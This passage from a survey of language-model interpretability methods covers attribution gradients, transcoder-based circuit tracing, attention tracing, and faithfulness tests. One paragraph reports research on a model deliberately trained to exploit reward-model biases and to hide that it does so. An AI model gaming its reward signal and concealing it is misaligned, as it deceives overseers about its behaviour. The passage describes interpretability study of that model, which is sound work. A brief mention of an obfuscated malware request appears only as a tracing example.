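*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair within a single attention head. Suppose a head divides its weight equally between two positions that hold the same information. If a researcher lowers one position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The researcher has to lower both scores to change the output.

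Gradients miss the effect for the same reason. If s_j is the attention weight on position j and g_j is the rate at which the target rises with that weight, then

gradient for the score of j = s_j × (g_j − sum over k of s_k × g_k)

When both weights are 0.5 and both values of g are 1, the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the keys and queries that made the head attend to those positions receive no attribution.

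GIM (gradient interaction modifications) leaves the forward pass unchanged but alters the backward pass in three ways. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. It treats the normalisation scale as a constant. Like AttnLRP, it also splits credit equally wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

Suppose the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the third position contains nothing useful (g = 0). The formula gives each of the first two scores a gradient of about 0.01. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the weights to roughly 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradients to about 0.04. They are larger because the third position has more weight, which makes it possible to see that the first two matter.

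Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models and six datasets by removing the highest-ranked tokens cumulatively and measuring the average fall in the model's output. These are the results for three of the models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where higher is better:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
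| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

GIM scored best on most combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over AttnLRP was often small. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the temperature change sometimes made the results worse, and Edin and colleagues could not explain why. When they ranked Llama 3.2 1B's internal components instead of words, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones.

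Edin and colleagues also could not show that GIM's better scores came from correcting self-repair, because changing the temperature alters the gradients in other ways. The case for crediting both redundant positions therefore rests partly on an argument about causation. If two soldiers fire at a prisoner and either shot would have killed him, they hold both soldiers responsible, even though removing one shot would not have saved him. By the same reasoning, a backup head that becomes active only after a researcher disables another head deserves no credit for the original answer.

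## What do graphs of learned features add?

Patching can show that an attention head or an MLP mattered to an answer, but not what information it contributed. An MLP has thousands of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, replaces the MLPs with an approximation built from learned features and graphs how those features affect one another on one prompt. The graph can include an intermediate step, such as the concept of Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

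### Building a copy that can be traced

The imitation is a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

features at layer k = JumpReLU( W_enc(k) · x(k) )

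imitated MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) · (features at layer k)

Here x(k) is the residual stream, W_enc turns it into features, W_dec turns features back into vectors, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises errors in the imitation. It also penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

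When the largest transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. But small errors in one layer also change the inputs to later layers, and the errors accumulate.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. They run the original model on that prompt, record the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, and add that difference to the copy as a constant error term. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same logits as the model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy reaches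 the answer in the same way as the model.

With so much held constant, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A node can be a feature, a token's embedding, an error term or an output logit. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = sum over layers ℓ of d(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) · e(t)

where a(s) is the source's activity, d(s, ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e(t) is the direction that the target responds to. J carries the vector from layer ℓ to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum covers the layers from the source up to the one just before the target.

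In an invented example, a "Digital" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a target feature that promotes words starting with D, so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. An acronym feature adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and an error term adds −0.3, so the target's total input is 2 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. If the target's threshold is 1, it becomes active with an activity of 2.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node to sum to one, and add up all routes to the output with the same series that VTRACE uses. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which usually removes nine-tenths of the nodes. A feature that lowers the output's logit can survive pruning because the ranking ignores the sign.

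### An acronym, step by step

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The three letters are a single token, so the model has to predict all three at once.

The pruned graph has a path from each of the three words. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote an acronym with D in the first open place, and those for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. These letter features activate others that promote the whole of "DAG" and raise its logit. Each group of features also affects the logit through attention heads, without passing through another MLP. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, also support "DAG".

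Researchers labeled each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, and they grouped features by hand. For instance, they treated three features that responded to "digital" in different spellings and contexts as one, because only the initial D mattered here.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by suppressing each group of features, setting it to the negative of its usual value. Suppressing a word weakened the features for its letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", as expected from the graph. But suppressing the features for the middle A barely changed the final answer until the researchers set them to minus five times their usual value.

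"National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Some of these tests could hardly fail, because the interventions also keep the attention patterns fixed, so measuring the direct effect of one feature on another nearly repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. The informative tests are of indirect effects, where suppressing one feature should change a second feature, and through it a third or the output.

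As a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much later features changed. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the size of its measured effect was 0.72. This is a good result for ranking features by importance, but it doesn't show whether the graphs predict the direction of an effect, because both quantities were unsigned.

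They also made the same perturbation in the corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap grew considerably over further layers, more in the size of the changes than in their direction. A long chain in a graph is therefore less reliable than a short one.

Cross-layer features make chains shorter, but the resulting graph can mislead readers about which layers carried the information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. That graph is much easier to read, but it omits a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across several layers.

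### Intermediate steps

The best-known result comes from the companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because the direct path alone would not produce "Sacramento".

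A second case shows the difference between information that is present in a model and information that contributes to its output. Lindsey and colleagues traced a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and not to admit it. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject. In one chat, the model added an unrequested rhyme after a poem, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of that addition from about 48% to 12%. In another, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. The bias features were active there too, but most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe features. Even so, giving the bias features negative values changed the answer to "vegetables".

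Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. They had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity to get many of these effects, as in the acronym test. Setting a feature to zero often left the output unchanged, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

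### What frozen attention and error terms hide

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which correctly shows where the name was copied from, and little else of interest. But the hard part of the task was finding the right word to copy, and that happened in the attention pattern, which the method takes as given.

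The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from the letter B in the list of options. A wrong answer of "C" could have a graph of the same shape, with the letter C as its source, so the graph does not explain why the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that are active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were crucial.

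Error terms cause a different kind of gap. They have edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. The graph contained refusal-related features at the start of the reply, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not find out what in the request had triggered those features. Text like this was presumably rare in the transcoder's training data. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the prompts that matter are often unusual.

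The graphs also include only active features by default, so they leave out any feature whose absence explains the answer.

### Explaining where a head looks

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the attention problem four months later. If each hidden state is a sum of features, a head's query-key score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of features:

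score = sum over i, j of a_i × a_j × (v_i · W_QK · v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Feature i is at the position that reads, and feature j is at the position it reads from. Each feature has an activity a and a vector v.

The researchers also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. They could then divide each edge among the heads of one layer. However, this method gives up the linear treatment of MLPs, so those parts of the graph are more specific to the prompt.

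In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had already marked "Sally" as such a name by copying information from the "Aunt" before it. When Kamath and colleagues stopped the later heads from matching on the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", the model predicted common aunt names instead. They had to do this in 3–10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the remaining heads more than halved the number of heads they had to change, so some of the remaining heads had probably been compensating, as in the Hydra study.

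For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to positions with "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. But even with the attention explained, error terms hid much of how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

The clearest case for tracing attention comes from two questions about a banana's colour. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both runs, similar banana features feed the features that determine the answer, so a graph with frozen attention barely explains why the answers differ. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not, and each turns what it copies into a different answer. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed "Yes" to "No".

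These sums explain the score of one position, but that position's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, added a tool from the OpenMOSS research team that includes attention in the tracing.

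### ACC++ and prompt-specific circuits

A method called ACC++ takes the competition between positions into account. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from a single head attending from one position to another, and ask what earlier components wrote to cause this. They split the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, using a standard decomposition:

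score = sum over k of (x(d) · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · x(s))

Here d is the position that attends, s is the position it attends to, and σ_k is the strength of the k-th pair of directions, u_k and v_k. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the components that wrote the removed signals. ACC++ can also find redundant signals because it removes candidates cumulatively.

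The newer version of the method needs one forward pass and no transcoder, second prompt or patching. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma 2 2B, its circuits averaged 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the earlier version.

These circuits differed from prompt to prompt. They depended heavily on the order of the two names in GPT-2 Small, and on minor changes of wording in Pythia 160M, another small open model. When Franco and colleagues translated the task, the model reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to the language. Most patching studies average a circuit over many prompts, so the result may mix several mechanisms.

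The removal test checks only whether one head would stop attending to a position. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on the answer separately and found that removing the signals often changed performance measurably. Each node is a whole head or MLP, so the graph doesn't show what an MLP computed from its input. The signals are also harder to describe in words than the method's title suggests. A language model wrote a description of each signal, and a judge model tested whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma, the largest of the three models.

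### Are learned features necessary?

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, for a 9-billion-parameter model. The transcoder is also the source of the error terms. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's own neurons may be good enough to use instead.

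An MLP expands its input into a long list of neuron activities, then compresses them into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had measured neurons after the compression, which mixes them. Measuring them before the compression gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method related to AttnLRP that needs one backward pass and treats attention weights as constants.

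They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and, much as in patching, measured the share of the logit difference between the two verb forms that the circuit preserved. A run with all neurons averaged counted as zero. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly the whole difference, which matched circuits made from sparse autoencoder features. The connections were less compact, since the researchers started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the difference.

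Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. The trace returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

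It is encouraging that two methods found such similar steps in different models, although the researchers knew which groups they were looking for. Using neurons removes the error terms but leaves attention frozen, so I expect this method to be just as uninformative about "Aunt Sally".

Other laboratories have also reproduced the original method. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from August 2025, describes work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. The graph for Gemma 2 2B also showed a path through "Texas" to "Austin", along with a shortcut that bypassed "Texas". Cross-layer transcoders generally produced better graphs than separate transcoders for each layer, but the difference was not dramatic.

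They also trained a GPT-2 transcoder to match the model's output probabilities more closely. The match improved, but the share of influence they could trace back to the prompt, rather than to error terms, fell slightly from 0.723 to 0.705, so a closer match does not necessarily give a more complete graph.

A graph can also mislead because it may predict the effects of interventions on one sum fairly well without revealing the model's general method of addition. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one set of paths for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit this pattern. Some features in the graph work like entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a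 number ending in 9. Other researchers have found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The joint post warns that transcoders can break such a structure into separate features, because their training rewards accurate outputs but doesn't preserve geometry.

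## How can an attribution be checked, and how often does it fail?

Attribution methods have no single failure rate, because researchers do not agree on a test. Nobody knows the true attribution for a large language model's answer, so most checks are indirect. Deng and colleagues note that different checks often lead to very different conclusions. The checks can also go wrong, as when random numbers scored higher than six of seven attribution methods on one measure from 2024.

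### Faithful and plausible explanations

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch use two extreme cases in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2024) to distinguish faithful explanations, which match the model's computation, from plausible ones, which only have to convince a person. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could follow. If researchers asked people which words they would rely on and presented those words as the model's reasons, the explanation would be entirely plausible but unrelated to the model.

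A plausible explanation can hide a bias. Lyu and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to give very little attention to words like "he" and "she", though it still relied on gender for its predictions. Anyone who trusted the attention weights would have thought the model was unbiased.

If an attribution seems implausible, such as one that credits "the" and "a" in a film review instead of "awesome", the method may be wrong, or the model may really depend on those words because of a quirk in its training data. Lyu and colleagues therefore advise against measuring faithfulness by human judgements of an explanation or by the correct answers to the task.

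A faithful score can still mislead a reader about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises many popular methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, for crediting "suppressor variables", which are inputs that help a model despite having no association with the target. (This statistical term is unrelated to suppressed outputs.) Suppose one instrument measures the temperature plus some random error, and another measures only that same error. A model can get the temperature right by subtracting the second reading from the first, so it needs the second reading even though that reading is unrelated to the temperature. A score that credits the second reading is right about what the model used, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know what predicts temperature.

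### Deleting and inserting words

The most common tests change the text. A deletion test, like those used on FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, removes the highest-scoring words first. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds them first, so a good ranking should restore the model's confidence quickly. Two related measures use a fixed set of top-ranked words:

comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without the top words

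sufficiency = confidence with the full text − confidence with only the top words

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence falls to 60% when "engrossing" and "moving" are removed, and to 90% when only those two words are kept. Comprehensiveness is then 35 points (higher is better) and sufficiency is 5 points (lower is better). If the review contained eight other words of equally strong praise, the same two words might still be sufficient, but removing them would hardly lower the classifier's confidence.

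As with leave-one-out, confidence may also fall simply because the shortened text is unnatural. Lyu and colleagues cite a study that removed the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images of image classifiers, then retrained the classifiers. They still had decent accuracy with 90% of each image removed. This suggests that much of the drop in ordinary deletion tests comes from showing the model strange inputs. Retraining avoids the problem, but it produces a different model from the one being explained.

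Lyu and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that these tests are circular. A deletion test treats the effect of deleting words as the truth, but that effect is itself the output of an attribution method. One popular deletion score even reduces to leave-one-out under certain constraints. Researchers can also search directly for the explanation with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Explanations found this way did decently on several other measures, so a good score on these tests has some meaning.

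A deletion test may give a higher score to whichever attribution method removes words in the same way as the test, as it may have done for DeltaTrace. This circularity does little harm if someone only wants to know what would happen without a certain sentence, but it matters more when the score is used as evidence that one method describes the model's computation better than another.

### When random scores come second

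Some tests use "soft" perturbations, which turn each word's attribution score into a probability. For sufficiency, the software keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. It then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved:

soft sufficiency = (change with everything blanked − change with the soft-masked text) / change with everything blanked

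Negative values count as zero, and higher values are better. Soft comprehensiveness instead removes each word with a probability equal to its score, then divides the resulting change by the change from blanking everything.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these measures favor methods whose scores are high on average. Suppose method A gives three words scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and method B gives them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16. Both methods rank the words identically, but A keeps 1.6 words on average and B keeps 0.96, which gives A an advantage on soft sufficiency.

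Their correction raises each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, π:

average of (score of word i)^α = π

In the example, squaring A's scores makes them identical to B's, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

The correction changed the ranking considerably. The table shows some of the sufficiency results on IMDb film reviews. The original test used eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and the corrected test added a ninth method and a second model, Mistral 7B.

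| Method | Average words kept | Original rank | Corrected rank across the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 1 | 3–5 |
| Random scores | 80 | 2 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 3 | 4–7 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 7 | 1–2 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 8 | 1–2 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting a token's representation to zero, rose from last place to first or second, probably because the original test had penalised it for keeping so few words.

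Even after the correction, comprehensiveness sometimes ranks random scores above real methods. On one model, random scores averaged higher across five datasets than three of the eight real methods. On the other model, they did better than every real method on the SST2 film-review sentences. Huang and Chan write that random scores perform poorly under the corrected measures, but their results support this much better for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness.

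They also report that Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one of them, this lead came entirely from BoolQ, a yes-or-no question dataset where all scores were much larger than on the other datasets. The corrected test still replaces embeddings with zeros, so it doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs.

### Tests with a known answer

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two simple checks, which Lyu and colleagues consider reasonable. An explanation should change if researchers replace the model's weights with random ones, or if they randomise the labels in its training data. Some popular methods for images failed the first check, including Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the gradient as it passes back through the network. Deng and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that this method recovers the input image instead of reflecting the network's decision.

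These checks can show that a method is unfaithful, but a method that passes them may still credit the wrong words, even though its attributions depend on the weights.

A stricter test plants a cue in the training data. In a version Lyu and colleagues describe, researchers assign positive and negative labels to texts at random, then change every article to "the" in the positive texts and "a" in the negative ones. The other words no longer predict the label, so a model that does better than chance must be using the articles, and a faithful method should credit them. The test provides good evidence because the researchers know in advance which words the model must be using, but a method that finds one obvious cue may still fail when a model combines many weak ones.

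Another check requires two models that always give the same outputs to have the same attributions. AttnLRP fails it because its scores for 2 × 3 × 4 depend on which numbers the network multiplies first. Lyu and colleagues don't accept that a faithful method must pass this check. Two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps, and it would be odd to require the same explanation for both. On this view, the dependence on order does not by itself prove that AttnLRP is unfaithful.

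### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The uniqueness of the Shapley value doesn't guarantee that it answers a user's question, though Deng and colleagues regard that uniqueness as strong theoretical support for its faithfulness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such attribution scores can be no better than guessing for some questions about how a model would behave if its input changed.

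The theorem covers methods whose scores are complete (they add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (adding two functions adds their scores). Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are continuous and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

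Even when an attribution score satisfies completeness, a user can't tell from the score alone whether slightly increasing the input will raise or lower the output. For example, two models might each have a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input reaches 0.9, then falls to 1 when the input is 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the total change in output, so the score is 1 for both models. But if these trends continue, a slight increase in the input will raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

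The same thing can happen in a model with many inputs. Suppose we add to the model's output a function of one input that is zero at both the baseline and the actual input, but steep near the actual input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with that baseline both give the added function a score of zero. Because both methods are linear, the scores for the whole model stay the same, even though a small change to that input may now have the opposite effect.

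The earlier table of small functions includes a similar case for words, which are not continuous. Shapley gives each of two words 0.5 whether the output needs both words or either one is enough. Removing one word lowers the output by 1 in the first case and doesn't change it in the second, so you can't tell from the scores whether a single deletion would matter.

The theorem shows that the scores alone can't guarantee a correct answer, but it doesn't show that these methods always fail on the models people use. If we know that a model is linear, for example, the scores do determine how its output will change. Plain gradients, which are not complete, correctly describe the effects of very small changes. The paper's experiments used tabular data and images, so they don't give a failure rate for language models.

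Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out whether an answer depends on a sentence, a user can remove the sentence and run the model again. The theorem doesn't apply here because the user doesn't have to infer the result from a score. However, broad questions can require too many runs to test directly. Testing every combination of 20 sentences takes more than a million.

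### How the ablation changes the circuit's score

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model and measuring how much of its performance remains. For GPT-2 Small's circuit on the Mary-and-John task, the usual score is

share recovered = (logit difference with only the circuit / logit difference in the full model) × 100

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score is highly sensitive to details of the ablation. They list six choices:

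- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace whole components, single connections or complete paths
- what to replace them with
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

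The choice of replacement determines how much of the task the circuit has to do. If researchers replace a head's output with its average over many prompts about two people and a gift, the average still contains whatever those prompts have in common. The circuit may then only need to choose between the two names, because the rest of the network still carries the information that a name comes next. If they use zeros instead, the circuit has to supply that information too.

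Two tests that sound equivalent can also differ. In one, researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit, so clean information can pass only through the circuit's own connections. In the other, they run a corrupted prompt and restore the clean outputs of the circuit's components. Those outputs also reach the rest of the model through connections outside the circuit.

The original researchers described the Mary-and-John circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the circuit scored higher. They also found scores above 100% and below 0%. A score can exceed 100% because ablation can remove components that reduce the correct answer's lead. If "Mary" scores 4 points higher than "John" in the full model and 5 points higher in the circuit alone, the share recovered is 125%. A circuit that scores 125%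 reproduces the model's behaviour less accurately than one that scores 100%.

A circuit's faithfulness score means little without a description of the ablation, and scores from different studies are often not comparable. Self-repair also makes the scores harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for the ones that researchers remove.

### An illusion in subspace patching

A patch can also succeed by creating an effect that was not there before. Subspace patching replaces only part of an activation, such as its value along one direction, and researchers use it to look for the direction that represents a particular concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how the method can identify the wrong direction.

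Suppose one component of a model outputs (1, 0) for the Colosseum prompt and (−1, 0) for the Louvre prompt. No later layer uses the first number. The second would make "Rome" more likely if it were positive, but it is 0 on both prompts. The component therefore has no influence on which city the model names.

Now take the direction halfway between the two numbers, (1, 1)/√2. To match the Colosseum run along this direction, a researcher has to add (1, 1) to the Louvre activation:

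(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model moves towards "Rome". The patch has turned a difference that the model ignored into a signal that neither original run contained, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to represent the city. Patching the whole component would give (1, 0) and have no effect, so comparing the two patches would reveal the problem in this example. The illusion can also affect subspaces with more than one dimension.

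In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the paper's definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the original researchers had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The dispute doesn't change the arithmetic above, so a successful subspace patch still needs further evidence that the model uses that direction in ordinary runs. But it suggests that splitting a direction into an ignored part and an inactive part isn't enough to dismiss an explanation.

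### Is there a reliable signal of progress?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues think the underlying problem is that researchers develop explanation methods before deciding what the explanations are for. In *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, they analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. About 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers. It agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers.

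They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, more than three-quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want explainability papers to state a precise goal and a claim that an experiment could refute. One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, long before anyone had a good theory of it, but they reply that its researchers could at least see predictions improving on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability has no comparable signal. They don't call for a pause on new methods, and they mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, not research on model internals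 for scientific understanding.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares interpretability methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well they find the components and connections responsible for a task. Methods based on attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep both did well. The other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable. The best method learned a subspace from examples labelled with that variable, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

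Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit part and improved on the earlier results, partly by combining several methods. Only one team entered the other part, and it also made gains. A shared benchmark makes results easier to compare, but its rankings still depend on the interventions it uses to score each method.

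## What does reading hidden states directly show?

Unlike attribution, which needs an output to explain, a read-out needs only a hidden state, so it can find information that never reaches the text. The main kinds of read-out are probes, which test for one property chosen in advance, and lenses, which give a ranked list of words.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state h:

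probability that the property holds = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To test whether a model represents the language of a text, researchers collect hidden states from Spanish and non-Spanish sentences, fit w and b on most of them, and measure accuracy on the rest. High accuracy means a flat boundary separates the two groups.

A probe may also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. Suppose a probe sorts words into nouns and verbs. A hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a large probe can memorise that "kitchen" is a noun and "describe" is a verb. Its accuracy would then show only that hidden states identify words.

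In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so "kitchen" might belong to class 7 in every sentence. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang then defined

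selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a small probe scores 96% and 70%. The large probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 5 points, compared with 26 for the small probe. The small probe's result is therefore much better evidence about the hidden states.

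Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better. Their design suits properties of single words but is harder to apply to properties of whole prompts, because prompts seldom repeat and a probe can't reuse a memorised label.

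### Removing what the probe found

A selective probe may still decode information that the model ignores. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information and measures what happens to the model's predictions:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the part of every hidden state that lies along the probe's direction: h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w.
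3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered states and compare its predictions with the originals.

Removing dozens of directions from a model's hidden states can damage the model whatever those directions represent, so the experiments on BERT included a control that removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy at detecting a property did not predict how much removing that property changed BERT's word predictions.

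This is good evidence against assuming that a model uses whatever can be decoded from its hidden states. But the test can err because linear removal can take out too little or too much. It may leave a non-linear trace that later layers can still use. It may also remove more than intended. For example, if most of the Spanish sentences in the data are about Spain, the direction that separates them from other sentences will partly represent Spain, so removing it will also remove some information about Spain.

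### The logit lens and the tuned lens

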